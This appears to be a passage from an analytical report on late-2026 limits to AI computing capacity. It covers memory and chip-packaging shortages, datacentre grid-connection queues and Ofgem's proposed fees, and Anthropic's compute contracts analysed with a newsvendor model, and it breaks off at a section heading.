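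Of the other two makers, Micron has reportedly sold 75% of its HBM output for 2027 and Samsung almost 80% of all its memory, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and factories take years to build.

Memory makers have an interest in telling customers to order early, so buyers' behaviour is better evidence. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

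Memory makers used to sell much of their output through informal understandings. They now want binding contracts of up to five years, with customers paying 25–30% in advance or sharing the cost of new factories, according to a Citi analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. With an advance payment at that rate, the buyer of a $10 billion order would pay $2.5–3 billion before receiving most of the chips. Nvidia and the big cloud companies can afford that, but most electronics companies cannot.

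Even a rich buyer may gain little by offering memory makers the same money as everyone else. An investor told a conference that Elon Musk had offered Samsung a long-term commitment to buy memory for Tesla, and then financing guarantees for new factories. The investor said Samsung's chairman replied each time that everyone else was offering the same, and asked what else Musk could do. Prepayment can help pay for factories that open in 2028 or later, but until then it mostly determines who gets the memory that existing factories can make.

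The shortage is hurting other industries because HBM and ordinary DRAM are made from the same supply of wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect the newest generation, HBM4, to need nearly four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, up from about three times. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their central processors. Engadget reports a projection that AI datacentres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026.

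The prices of some memory chips have risen tenfold in a year, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft's Xbox costs a third more than a year ago, and Apple has raised the starting price of its most expensive iPhones by $100. Smaller companies have also lost supplies they thought were secure. W5 Technologies, which makes communications equipment for the defence industry, learned in the spring that a supplier had diverted its servers to a "more important order".

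High DRAM prices also give memory makers less reason to produce HBM. HBM costs about 30% more than ordinary DRAM, according to Engadget. If this is the difference per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM brings in less than half as much as a wafer of ordinary memory. AI companies will probably have to pay much more to get memory makers to move wafers to HBM. The investment bank Macquarie expects the price of HBM to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026).

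A slump in consumer electronics would also free up less capacity for HBM than one might expect. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments would release ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would meet only a fifth to a quarter of that demand. SemiAnalysis expects shipments to fall by 10–15%, which would free much less.

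### More packaging, inside and outside TSMC

Packaging is the easiest of the three inputs to expand. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), whereas a new logic factory takes years. Analysts cited in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect TSMC's CoWoS capacity to double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. Estimates vary a lot, however, and Epoch AI used an estimate of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

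Sources disagree about whether packaging still limits accelerator production. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the constraint was easing, and that TSMC had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its supply of 3-nanometre wafers could fill. But *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei called capacity "extremely tight" in July. DIGITIMES found it full in November, and UDN's analysts also think packaging has grown more slowly than TSMC's logic customers need. These reports make it hard to defend the claim that the packaging shortage ended in 2025, but a full packaging line does not prove that packaging is the binding constraint, since a manufacturer that matches its packaging capacity to its wafer supply will use all of both.

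The number of finished chips will grow more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers because packages are getting larger. TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it plans one 14 times that area in 2028, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. If every customer moved from the smaller size to the larger one, twice as many wafers would make about a fifth fewer packages. Each package would hold much more logic and memory, so total computing power could still rise, but only if HBM makers could supply the extra stacks.

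Designers also have alternatives to TSMC for packaging. Intel's EMIB replaces most of the expensive interposer with small silicon bridges in the base of the package. It should be cheaper, but wiring density in the base limits its performance, according to the research firm TrendForce in UDN's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*. TrendForce expects Google to start using an advanced version in 2027. DIGITIMES analysts expect Google to start in the first half of 2028, and Amazon to use another version for some Trainium 3 chips a year earlier, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

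Intel's contribution will be small at first. Analysts expect it to have capacity equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, about a tenth of the 180,000 that DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need. TSMC would still package 86% of high-end accelerators that year. Wei said TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and then ran short, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. That makes trying Intel less risky, but customers who want to rely less on TSMC would still depend on it as a backup.

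ASE and Amkor, which package chips for other companies, will probably help more in the short run. DIGITIMES expects demand for their CoWoS-like packaging to be 5.5 times as high in 2027 as in 2026. Most of the increase will come from AMD's and Nvidia's server processors rather than accelerators. Moving these processors to ASE and Amkor frees capacity on TSMC's lines for accelerators, so accelerator supply can rise even if the two companies package none themselves.

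Nvidia is spending billions of dollars on new packaging lines at ASE's subsidiary SPIL, which will reserve the added capacity for Nvidia when it becomes available by mid-2029, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). Nvidia has also made agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, including prepayments. These deals help Nvidia's competitors only to the extent that Nvidia gives up capacity at TSMC.

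Nvidia is also paying for more testing capacity and more substrates, the boards that finished packages sit on. New substrate lines will start up between 2027 and 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA To Expand Global Manufacturing Capacity To Meet AI Demand* (2026). The minimum rule could include a ratio for each of these inputs, and any of them could become the smallest once memory and logic are easier to get.

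None of this packaging capacity reduces the need for TSMC's wafers. Amkor and Intel can package dies that TSMC has made, but they cannot supply those dies if TSMC lacks the capacity to make them.

### More memory suppliers and new factories

The move to HBM4 could let buyers use more of the memory the three makers already produce. Chip designers test each maker's HBM before putting it in an accelerator, so a stack that is too slow for Nvidia adds nothing to Nvidia's supply. NVIDIA (2025) described Samsung as a key supplier of both HBM4 and its predecessor, HBM3E. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that Samsung and SK Hynix were making better progress than Micron towards the speeds Nvidia wants, which are hard to reach without discarding many stacks.

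Having two or three approved suppliers protects a designer if one has a production problem, and it may weaken SK Hynix's bargaining position. SK Hynix's lead seems to be shrinking. The investment bank Nomura now puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at almost half, compared with 57% in 2025, though the two figures come from different trackers. But an approved supplier still has to find wafers. If Samsung makes more HBM on its existing lines, it has to make less ordinary DRAM, so the shortage moves to memory for phones, PCs and the central processors in AI servers.

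Only new factories can substantially increase the supply of both kinds of memory. SK Hynix expects its newest plant, M15X, to be at full capacity by the end of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The next big additions to the industry's capacity come in 2028, so the shortage is likely to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history.

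New logic factories follow a similar timetable. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, at a further factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and at its second Japanese factory some time in 2028. These dates come from UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). If the logic factories open on time and memory production does not catch up, most of the dies they produce will have to wait for HBM.

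The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. HBM accounted for about a fifth of DRAM production in 2026, so using all the new capacity for HBM would at least double its output. Memory makers are unlikely to do that while ordinary DRAM is also scarce and highly profitable. A Samsung executive expects HBM's share of production to reach nearly 30% in 2027, and some forecasters expect almost 40% by 2029. Some investors fear a glut by then, but SK Hynix's chairman expects production to lag about 20% behind demand until at least 2030.

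## Announced, contracted and running datacentre capacity

Companies measure a datacentre's capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), the most power it can draw at one moment. Headlines often add up gigawatts that are at very different stages:

| Stage | What has happened | Cost of giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has made a plan public | Almost nothing |
| In the grid queue | A developer has asked for a connection, and may have accepted an offer | Usually little |
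| Contracted | A customer has agreed to pay for the capacity | Often a large payment |
| Running | The site has power and computers, and customers are using them | The income from a finished site |

"Contracted" is confusing because grid companies also use it for projects that have accepted a connection offer. Those projects are still in the queue, and although they have a claim on future power, they may have no customer, building or chips.

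In November 2026 the IEA put the world's available datacentre capacity of all kinds at 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Even finished sites rarely draw their full power. The IEA estimates that datacentres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 GW, less than half the capacity available a year later. Operators fill new sites with servers gradually, and they often ask for bigger grid connections than they need at first.

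### Why plans add up to too much

Suppose a developer wants to build one 100 MW datacentre. It announces the plan and applies for a grid connection in three places, because it doesn't know which will get power and planning permission first. Adding the announced capacity to the three applications gives 400 MW, but at most 100 MW will be built. If the project has a 60% chance of completion, the expected capacity is 60 MW. A sound count would include each project once, at the furthest stage it has reached, and multiply its size by its chance of completion.

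The chances that planned sites will be built are hard to estimate, partly because they depend on each other. If five developers each plan a site for the same customer, and the customer wants only one, four will fail however good their plans are. The landlord, the cloud company and the AI developer may also each announce the same site.

Many planned datacentres are delayed or cancelled. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US capacity planned for 2026 already faced delays or cancellation by the middle of the year. The IEA reports that China has cancelled a large number of projects and that the Chinese president has warned against overinvestment. In the Middle East, planned gigawatt-scale sites total roughly ten times the region's installed capacity, but most are at a very early stage.

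The European Union's pipeline of datacentre projects is 2.3 times its installed capacity. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI datacentres together appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon site for Anthropic in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

Even so, the building boom is real. The IEA follows 93 large AI sites by satellite, which gives better evidence of construction than a press release. The sites' estimated capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete.

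### From a field to a running site

A datacentre developer needs land and permits, a grid connection or its own generators, electrical equipment such as transformers, a building, and finally the chips. Many of these steps can overlap, so the slowest one usually sets the opening date.

A developer that already has its land and permits and joins a grid queue in December 2026 would get power in December 2031 if the wait is five years, the short end of the IEA's range for slow places. To be ready by then, it must order its transformer by the end of 2028 if delivery takes three years, and start building by the end of 2029 if construction takes two. It can leave ordering the chips until 2031. The developer therefore has to request power years before it knows which chips it will install, which may be one reason developers request too much.

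Equipment may take longer to arrive than this example assumes. NYU DRI puts the wait for a transformer at four to five years, while the IEA's April 2026 report gives an average of two to three. The figures may cover different sizes of transformer or different countries. With a five-year wait, the developer would have to order the transformer as soon as they joined the queue, before they could be sure of a connection.

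Datacentres can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, but their demand can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, and the generators need backup for breakdowns. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant must build 30–70% extra generating capacity, so a 100 MW datacentre would need 130–170 MW. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and some companies have turned to jet engines instead, although those are scarce too.

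On-site power also shows how far plans can exceed what is likely to be built. Tom's Hardware reports about 180 GW planned or under construction in the United States. In April, the IEA expected only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to be powering datacentres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the US projects it tracked had started clearing land or building by April.

### Britain's queue

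Contracted connection offers for all large electricity users in Great Britain rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Great Britain's peak electricity demand is about 45 GW.

The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) reports that datacentres account for at least 80 GW of the total queue, while Ofgem's analysis gives about 73 GW across some 315 projects. Because both figures cover the whole queue, they don't show how much of the 84 GW rise came from datacentres.

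It is very unlikely that all 73 GW in the queue will be built. Ofgem estimates that building it all would cost £693 billion, about 23% of Britain's annual economic output. The queue also equals about 60% of the 120 GW that the IEA expects the world to add by the end of the decade. Forty projects of 500 MW or more account for 43% of the queue, so cancelling a few of them could reduce the total a lot.

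Developers apply several times, according to Ofgem, because land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, and joining the queue costs very little. Holding several places also protects a developer against delays at any one of them. A developer that plans to sell sites rather than build on them may need only one sale to make a good return. Between May 2024 and August 2025, at least 9 GW of battery projects in the queue for the high-voltage network became datacentre projects.

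These extra places in the queue delay other projects. Network companies have to plan for every project with a connection offer, so a site that will never open can hold capacity that another could use. The queue also influences where the companies build new lines, and consumers may pay for lines in the wrong places.

### A price for holding a place

Ofgem proposes that datacentres above 40 MW provide financial security when they accept a connection offer. They would get it back when the site received power and lose it if they withdrew or broke the rules. The amount would be 2.5–7.5% of an average datacentre's construction cost, or £237,500 to £712,500 per MW. A 100 MW project would have to provide about £24 million to £71 million.

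The effect on speculation depends on the odds of success. Let V be the profit from selling a site with a connection, q the chance of selling it, and F the fee lost if the project fails. If the buyer takes over the security and other costs are negligible, holding a place is worthwhile when

qV > (1 − q)F, or q > F/(V + F).

Without a fee, any chance of a sale makes it worthwhile for a developer to hold a place. If a connection added £50 million to the value of a 100 MW site (an invented figure), the developer would need at least a 32% chance of selling it to break even under the lowest fee, and 59% under the highest. A developer who held three places and sold only one would lose two fees. At the lowest rate, these would total £47.5 million, nearly all of the profit from the sale.

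The fee alone would not remove every weak project, because a developer who has put up the money would lose it by quitting and so has a reason to keep a struggling project going. Ofgem acknowledges this drawback but prefers a single payment because it is simple and deters speculators from the start. Of 120 respondents to an earlier consultation, 76 supported some kind of fee, but more of them favoured one that rose over time or was refunded in stages than a single payment.

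Ofgem therefore also proposes milestones at which developers would have to show that they had a credible customer, had bought equipment with long delivery times, and had the money and skill to finish. Projects that missed a milestone could lose their place in the queue. The equipment test is a good one because few speculators would buy transformers for a site they never meant to build. The customer test is riskier because it could exclude serious companies that start building before they have a tenant. Ofgem plans separate rules for sites that their owners will run and sites for lease or sale, which may reduce that risk.

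Ofgem's wider reforms to the connection queue have already brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, according to Capacity's *UK energy regulator promises power crackdown for data centres*. The consultation on the datacentre measures closed on 16 September 2026, and Ofgem planned to decide later in the year.

### American orders and global queues

The United States has taken a less prescriptive approach. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sent orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees. FERC had preliminarily found that the operators' rules may be unjust and unreasonable because they do not deal adequately with large users such as datacentres (Beveridge & Diamond, *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*, 2026). The operators had 60 days to defend their rules or propose changes (Baker Botts,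 2026).

In its order to PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia, FERC objected to unclear procedures for applying and for studying requests, and to too little protection for other customers against paying for datacentres' grid upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). But FERC's orders themselves changed no rules and connected no customers, and they don't cover Texas's main grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

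More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This total is a poor measure of datacentre demand because it also includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries. The often-quoted American figures of 2,600 GW and a five-year wait have the same problem, because they cover power plants and batteries waiting to join the grid. They also date from 2024.

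Some of the delay comes from rules rather than a shortage of power lines. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connections could let up to 1,600 GW of the queued projects connect in the near term. With a flexible connection, a datacentre gets power sooner but agrees to draw less from the grid when supply is tight, perhaps by switching to batteries.

### What the IEA expects by 2030

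The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that datacentres will use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double the 485 TWh they used in 2025. In April it projected 950 TWh. The new figure implies average growth of about 16% a year, slightly less than the 17% in 2025, though investment is rising much faster. The IEA says its projection would be higher without shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

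The IEA also warns that planned datacentres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can now support at peak demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Some of these projects may move to places with spare power, so cancellations in Virginia might not reduce the world total by the same amount.

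### Local opposition

Local opposition can stop a project that has funding and a place in the queue. According to figures cited by the IEA, 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed amid local concerns in the second quarter of 2025. At the IEA's cost of $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt for an advanced AI datacentre, these projects would total about 2–2.5 GW. The capacity would be several times larger if the project values exclude the computers. The $98 billion also includes delayed projects, so it overstates the permanent loss.

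Residents worry about the environment and especially about their electricity bills. The IEA has not yet found a clear link between datacentre growth and higher electricity prices, Tom's Hardware reports. A datacentre can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the grid's fixed costs. If it needs new lines and the utility spreads the cost across all customers, bills go up. Rules that make datacentres pay for their own grid upgrades could remove one important reason for opposition, though they would do nothing about noise or water use.

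Opposition could also make projects more expensive. At least 37 American states offered tax incentives for datacentres in late 2025, and the IEA thinks growing hostility could put them at risk.

### Does power or chip supply set the limit?

In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. In May 2026 another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* that the tightest limit was shifting to chip production. CNAS agrees that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, so the two reports mostly describe different years.

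CNAS relies heavily on statements by executives. For example, OpenAI's chief operating officer said in March 2026 that the bottleneck was memory and had previously been power. This is useful evidence because OpenAI buys both. CNAS also points out that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago. The higher rent shows a shortage of running computers but not which input is short, since it covers electricity and datacentre space as well as the chip. Unused chips in warehouses would be better evidence of a power shortage, and empty racks in powered buildings would be better evidence of a chip shortage.

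Companies also report different constraints. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI said a few months later that its limit had moved from power to chips.

Geography explains much of the remaining disagreement. Companies can ship chips to places with spare power more easily than they can bring power to a grid that has none to spare. Electricity can therefore be the limit in Northern Virginia while chips are the limit worldwide. CNAS notes that executives who blame a shortage of chips are already counting on datacentres abroad, and that restricting chip exports to allied countries could make power the tightest constraint again.

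The limits set by grid connections and memory production seem to be close together. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of datacentre capacity by the end of the decade, about three quarters of it for AI, which is roughly 22 GW of AI capacity a year. Analysts cited by the IEA in April estimated that memory production could support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The two figures are not independent, because the IEA took chip shortages into account in its projection. But they suggest that a modest delay in either grid connections or memory production could change which one limits the total.

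Shortages can also cause each other. CNAS explains that a company expecting to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. There are then too few chips when the power becomes available.

In late 2026, the supply of chips, especially memory, probably limits how much AI computing capacity the world can add, while access to power largely determines where that capacity goes and which companies can use their chips on time. That could change from 2028, when large new memory factories are due to open but many of the grid connections developers are requesting today will not be ready.

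### Landlords and small cloud firms

The company that trains a model may be several steps removed from the company that arranged the datacentre's power. Ofgem finds that some datacentre developers only assemble land, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package. Co-location providers own and operate datacentres and rent them to others, including hyperscalers. A neo-cloud may rent such a building, fill it with accelerators and rent those to an AI developer. If the building's owner gets its transformer a year late, the AI developer gets its computing capacity late too.

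Small cloud firms, known as neo-clouds, may finish datacentres late if they cannot raise money, even if the grid connection is ready. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their datacentres from their own income, but neo-clouds rely more on investors, who have become less enthusiastic. By February 2026 neo-clouds had lost almost all the stock market value they had gained since March 2025, according to the IEA. A fund that holds shares in such companies had fallen more than 43% in 2026 by the time of the November outlook, Asianet Newsable reports.

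Landlords also depend on AI developers. Ofgem notes that many companies are trying to build datacentres for a comparatively small number of customers. A large AI developer can therefore bargain hard before it signs, but its position is weaker afterwards, because competitors may have taken the other powered sites and a new site could spend years in a queue for power.

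## Demand forecasts, long contracts and who pays for errors

An AI developer has to buy most of its computing capacity before it knows how many customers will want it. Anthropic served its customers in mid-2026 with capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware), and some of its newer agreements cover chips that will arrive as late as 2031. Its customers commit to much less. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Much of that revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

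Developers lose sales to competitors when they buy too few chips and owe money for unused ones when they buy too many. Contracts, loans and guarantees determine how developers, suppliers and lenders share the cost of unused chips.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys the day's papers each morning and can't sell the leftovers at night. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short, Co the cost of having one unit too many, and F(Q) the chance that demand turns out no greater than Q, the amount bought. Another unit is worth buying as long as

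(1 − F(Q)) × Cu > F(Q) × Co.

The best amount is where the two sides are equal, which gives

F(Q) = Cu/(Cu + Co).

If a shortage and a surplus cost the same per unit, the ratio is 0.5 and the buyer should aim for the median forecast, the level that demand has an even chance of exceeding. If a shortage costs more, the buyer should aim higher.

Suppose a dollar of compute brings in r dollars when customers use it and nothing when it sits idle. Buying a dollar too little then costs r − 1 dollars in lost profit, and buying a dollar too much costs $1. The cost of buying too little, divided by the sum of the two costs, is (r − 1)/r. Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a ratio of 0.52, so by this rule it should have bought enough compute to meet roughly the median demand forecast.

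But the $2.08 is based on all of Anthropic's compute, including research. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $2.38 billion on serving customers and had revenue of $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent serving them. That gives a ratio of 0.85.

How much the developer should buy at a ratio of 0.85 depends on how uncertain demand is. Suppose demand follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve suited to quantities that grow by multiplying, and one standard deviation is a factor of two. Demand then has about a two-in-three chance of being between half the median and twice the median. A ratio of 0.85 corresponds to 1.05 standard deviations above the median, so the developer should buy 2^1.05, or about 2.1, times the median.

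### Why the averages are a poor guide

Neither $2.08 nor $6.80 measures what the next dollar of compute would earn, and $6.80 is probably too high an estimate. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute. A company in that position can serve its best-paying customers first, so extra capacity would go to customers who would pay less, and the company might have to lower its prices to fill all of it. The $6.80 figure also leaves out marketing and the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell its models.

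The figure of $2.08 in revenue per compute dollar is probably too low for a decision about serving capacity, because it includes research compute, which mostly attracts future customers. It also changes quickly. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so revenue per compute dollar fell to about $1.72. Applying the rule to that figure would mean buying less than the median forecast.

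The cost of a shortage also depends on how the developer can respond. If it can rent extra compute at short notice for 1.5 times the usual price, being a dollar short costs it only 50 cents and the ratio falls to 0.33. Anthropic rents short-term capacity at higher prices, but in a severe shortage there may be none to rent. A shortage can also cost more than one lost sale, because a customer who leaves for a competitor may never return.

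Spare compute isn't worthless either, because researchers can use it. If each unused dollar produces research worth s dollars, a surplus costs only 1 − s and the ratio becomes (r − 1)/(r − s). The table shows how much these assumptions matter, with s set at 50 cents for illustration:

| Assumption | Ratio | Amount to buy, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| $1.72 per compute dollar (Q3 2026) | 0.42 | 0.9 |
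| $2.08 per compute dollar (Q2 2026) | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| $2.08, spare compute worth half its cost | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| $6.80 per serving dollar, less reseller fees and marketing | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| $6.80 per serving dollar | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| $6.80, spare compute worth half its cost | 0.92 | 2.7 |

The highest answer is three times the lowest, and all of them come from the accounts of one company in one year.

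### When a wrong guess means bankruptcy

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, so it counts a $100 billion loss as a hundred times worse than a $1 billion loss. The larger loss is much worse than that for a company it would bankrupt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the risk of ordering too much compute on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. But revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold each year, and only $100 billion if the growth came a year late. Amodei said that with a $1 trillion compute bill, Anthropic would go bankrupt even if its revenue were $800 billion.

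Amodei is cautious even though he finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the same interview, he guessed that the industry was building 10–15 GW of compute in 2026 and might build 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of datacentre capacity of all kinds by the end of the decade, so at least one of these forecasts is badly wrong.

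The Decoder reports that Anthropic buys an amount of compute it thinks it could pay for even in a "10th percentile" scenario, meaning one of the worst tenth of outcomes. Under the lognormal assumption above, demand at the 10th percentile is 41% of the median. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, that demand would pay for 86% of the compute needed to meet median demand, if the company had no savings and no other costs. This limit is lower than the newsvendor answer for the same $2.08, and far lower than 2.1 times the median. At $3 of revenue per dollar of compute, the limit would rise to 1.2 times the median, which fits Amodei's remark in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* that the company's margins determine how much room it has for error.

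Anthropic then underestimated demand. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew 80-fold at an annualised rate in the first quarter of 2026, Amodei said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026). An annualised rate assumes that a quarter's growth repeats for four quarters, so the business roughly tripled in three months. At a tenfold annual rate, it would have grown by about 80% in that time.

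When its coding tool became popular in 2025, Anthropic had to limit free use and raise some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. It later signed dozens of contracts and rented capacity from Elon Musk, a competitor. Tom Brown, who runs its computing, said in September 2026 that finding enough capacity was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". His claim is believable because limiting use and paying a competitor both hurt Anthropic's business, although executives who are about to sell shares have a reason to describe demand as overwhelming.

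### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives an unusually detailed view of what a frontier developer has promised its suppliers. Tom's Hardware lists these agreements:

| Partner | Hardware | Sum | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only after a default |
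| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
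| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026–May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only after missed targets or a serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

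Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than it promised Google, it "must pay Google the difference", according to a draft of the prospectus quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

Take-or-pay terms move the risk of a bad forecast from the cloud company to the developer. Without them, a cloud company would be reluctant to spend billions on a datacentre for one customer, and the promise of payment also makes it easier to borrow the money.

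The SpaceXAI contract, by contrast, lets Anthropic leave on 90 days' notice after the first few months. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, so if demand collapsed, Anthropic would owe roughly $9 billion for the notice period instead of years of rent. This makes Co much smaller in the newsvendor formula, which makes it safe to buy more. SpaceXAI can also cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic gives up some security in exchange for flexibility.

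### Why the published totals differ

Press figures for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The October prospectus left the company's total blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains, so journalists added up different sets of contracts. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives further figures from Fortune. Anthropic published its own total in November, and Financial Express and Observer report successive versions of it.

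| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | UA.News | Agreements that begin in 2026–2027 |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda |
| $518 billion | Reuters | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and AMD, in a September draft |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus chip leases |
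| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the agreements in the table of contracts |
| $895.4 billion | Financial Express | Anthropic's own total at 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | Anthropic's own total in its 10 November filing |

Most of the differences come from which deals each total includes and the date of its figures. Using the October figures for the same six partners raises the Reuters total to $571 billion, because the SpaceXAI deal alone had grown by $36 billion. Adding Nscale and Lambda brings it to $657 billion, and adding the TPU capacity reserved for 2028–2031 gives the $782–807 billion that Tom's Hardware calculated.

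UA.News probably misdates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, since Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchases at that time at about $55 billion, excluding leases. Kahn's $750 billion must include more than the Broadcom leases, because adding those to the $475 billion gives only about $637 billion.

The company's own total is the best one to use, although it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the others. It runs to 2045, but the last of the named contracts ends in 2036, so it must include agreements that the prospectus doesn't describe individually. Journalists' totals also include the maximum value of contracts that Anthropic can cancel. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion it counted was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the share that remains when SpaceXAI and AMD are excluded.

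### Whether revenue can cover the bill

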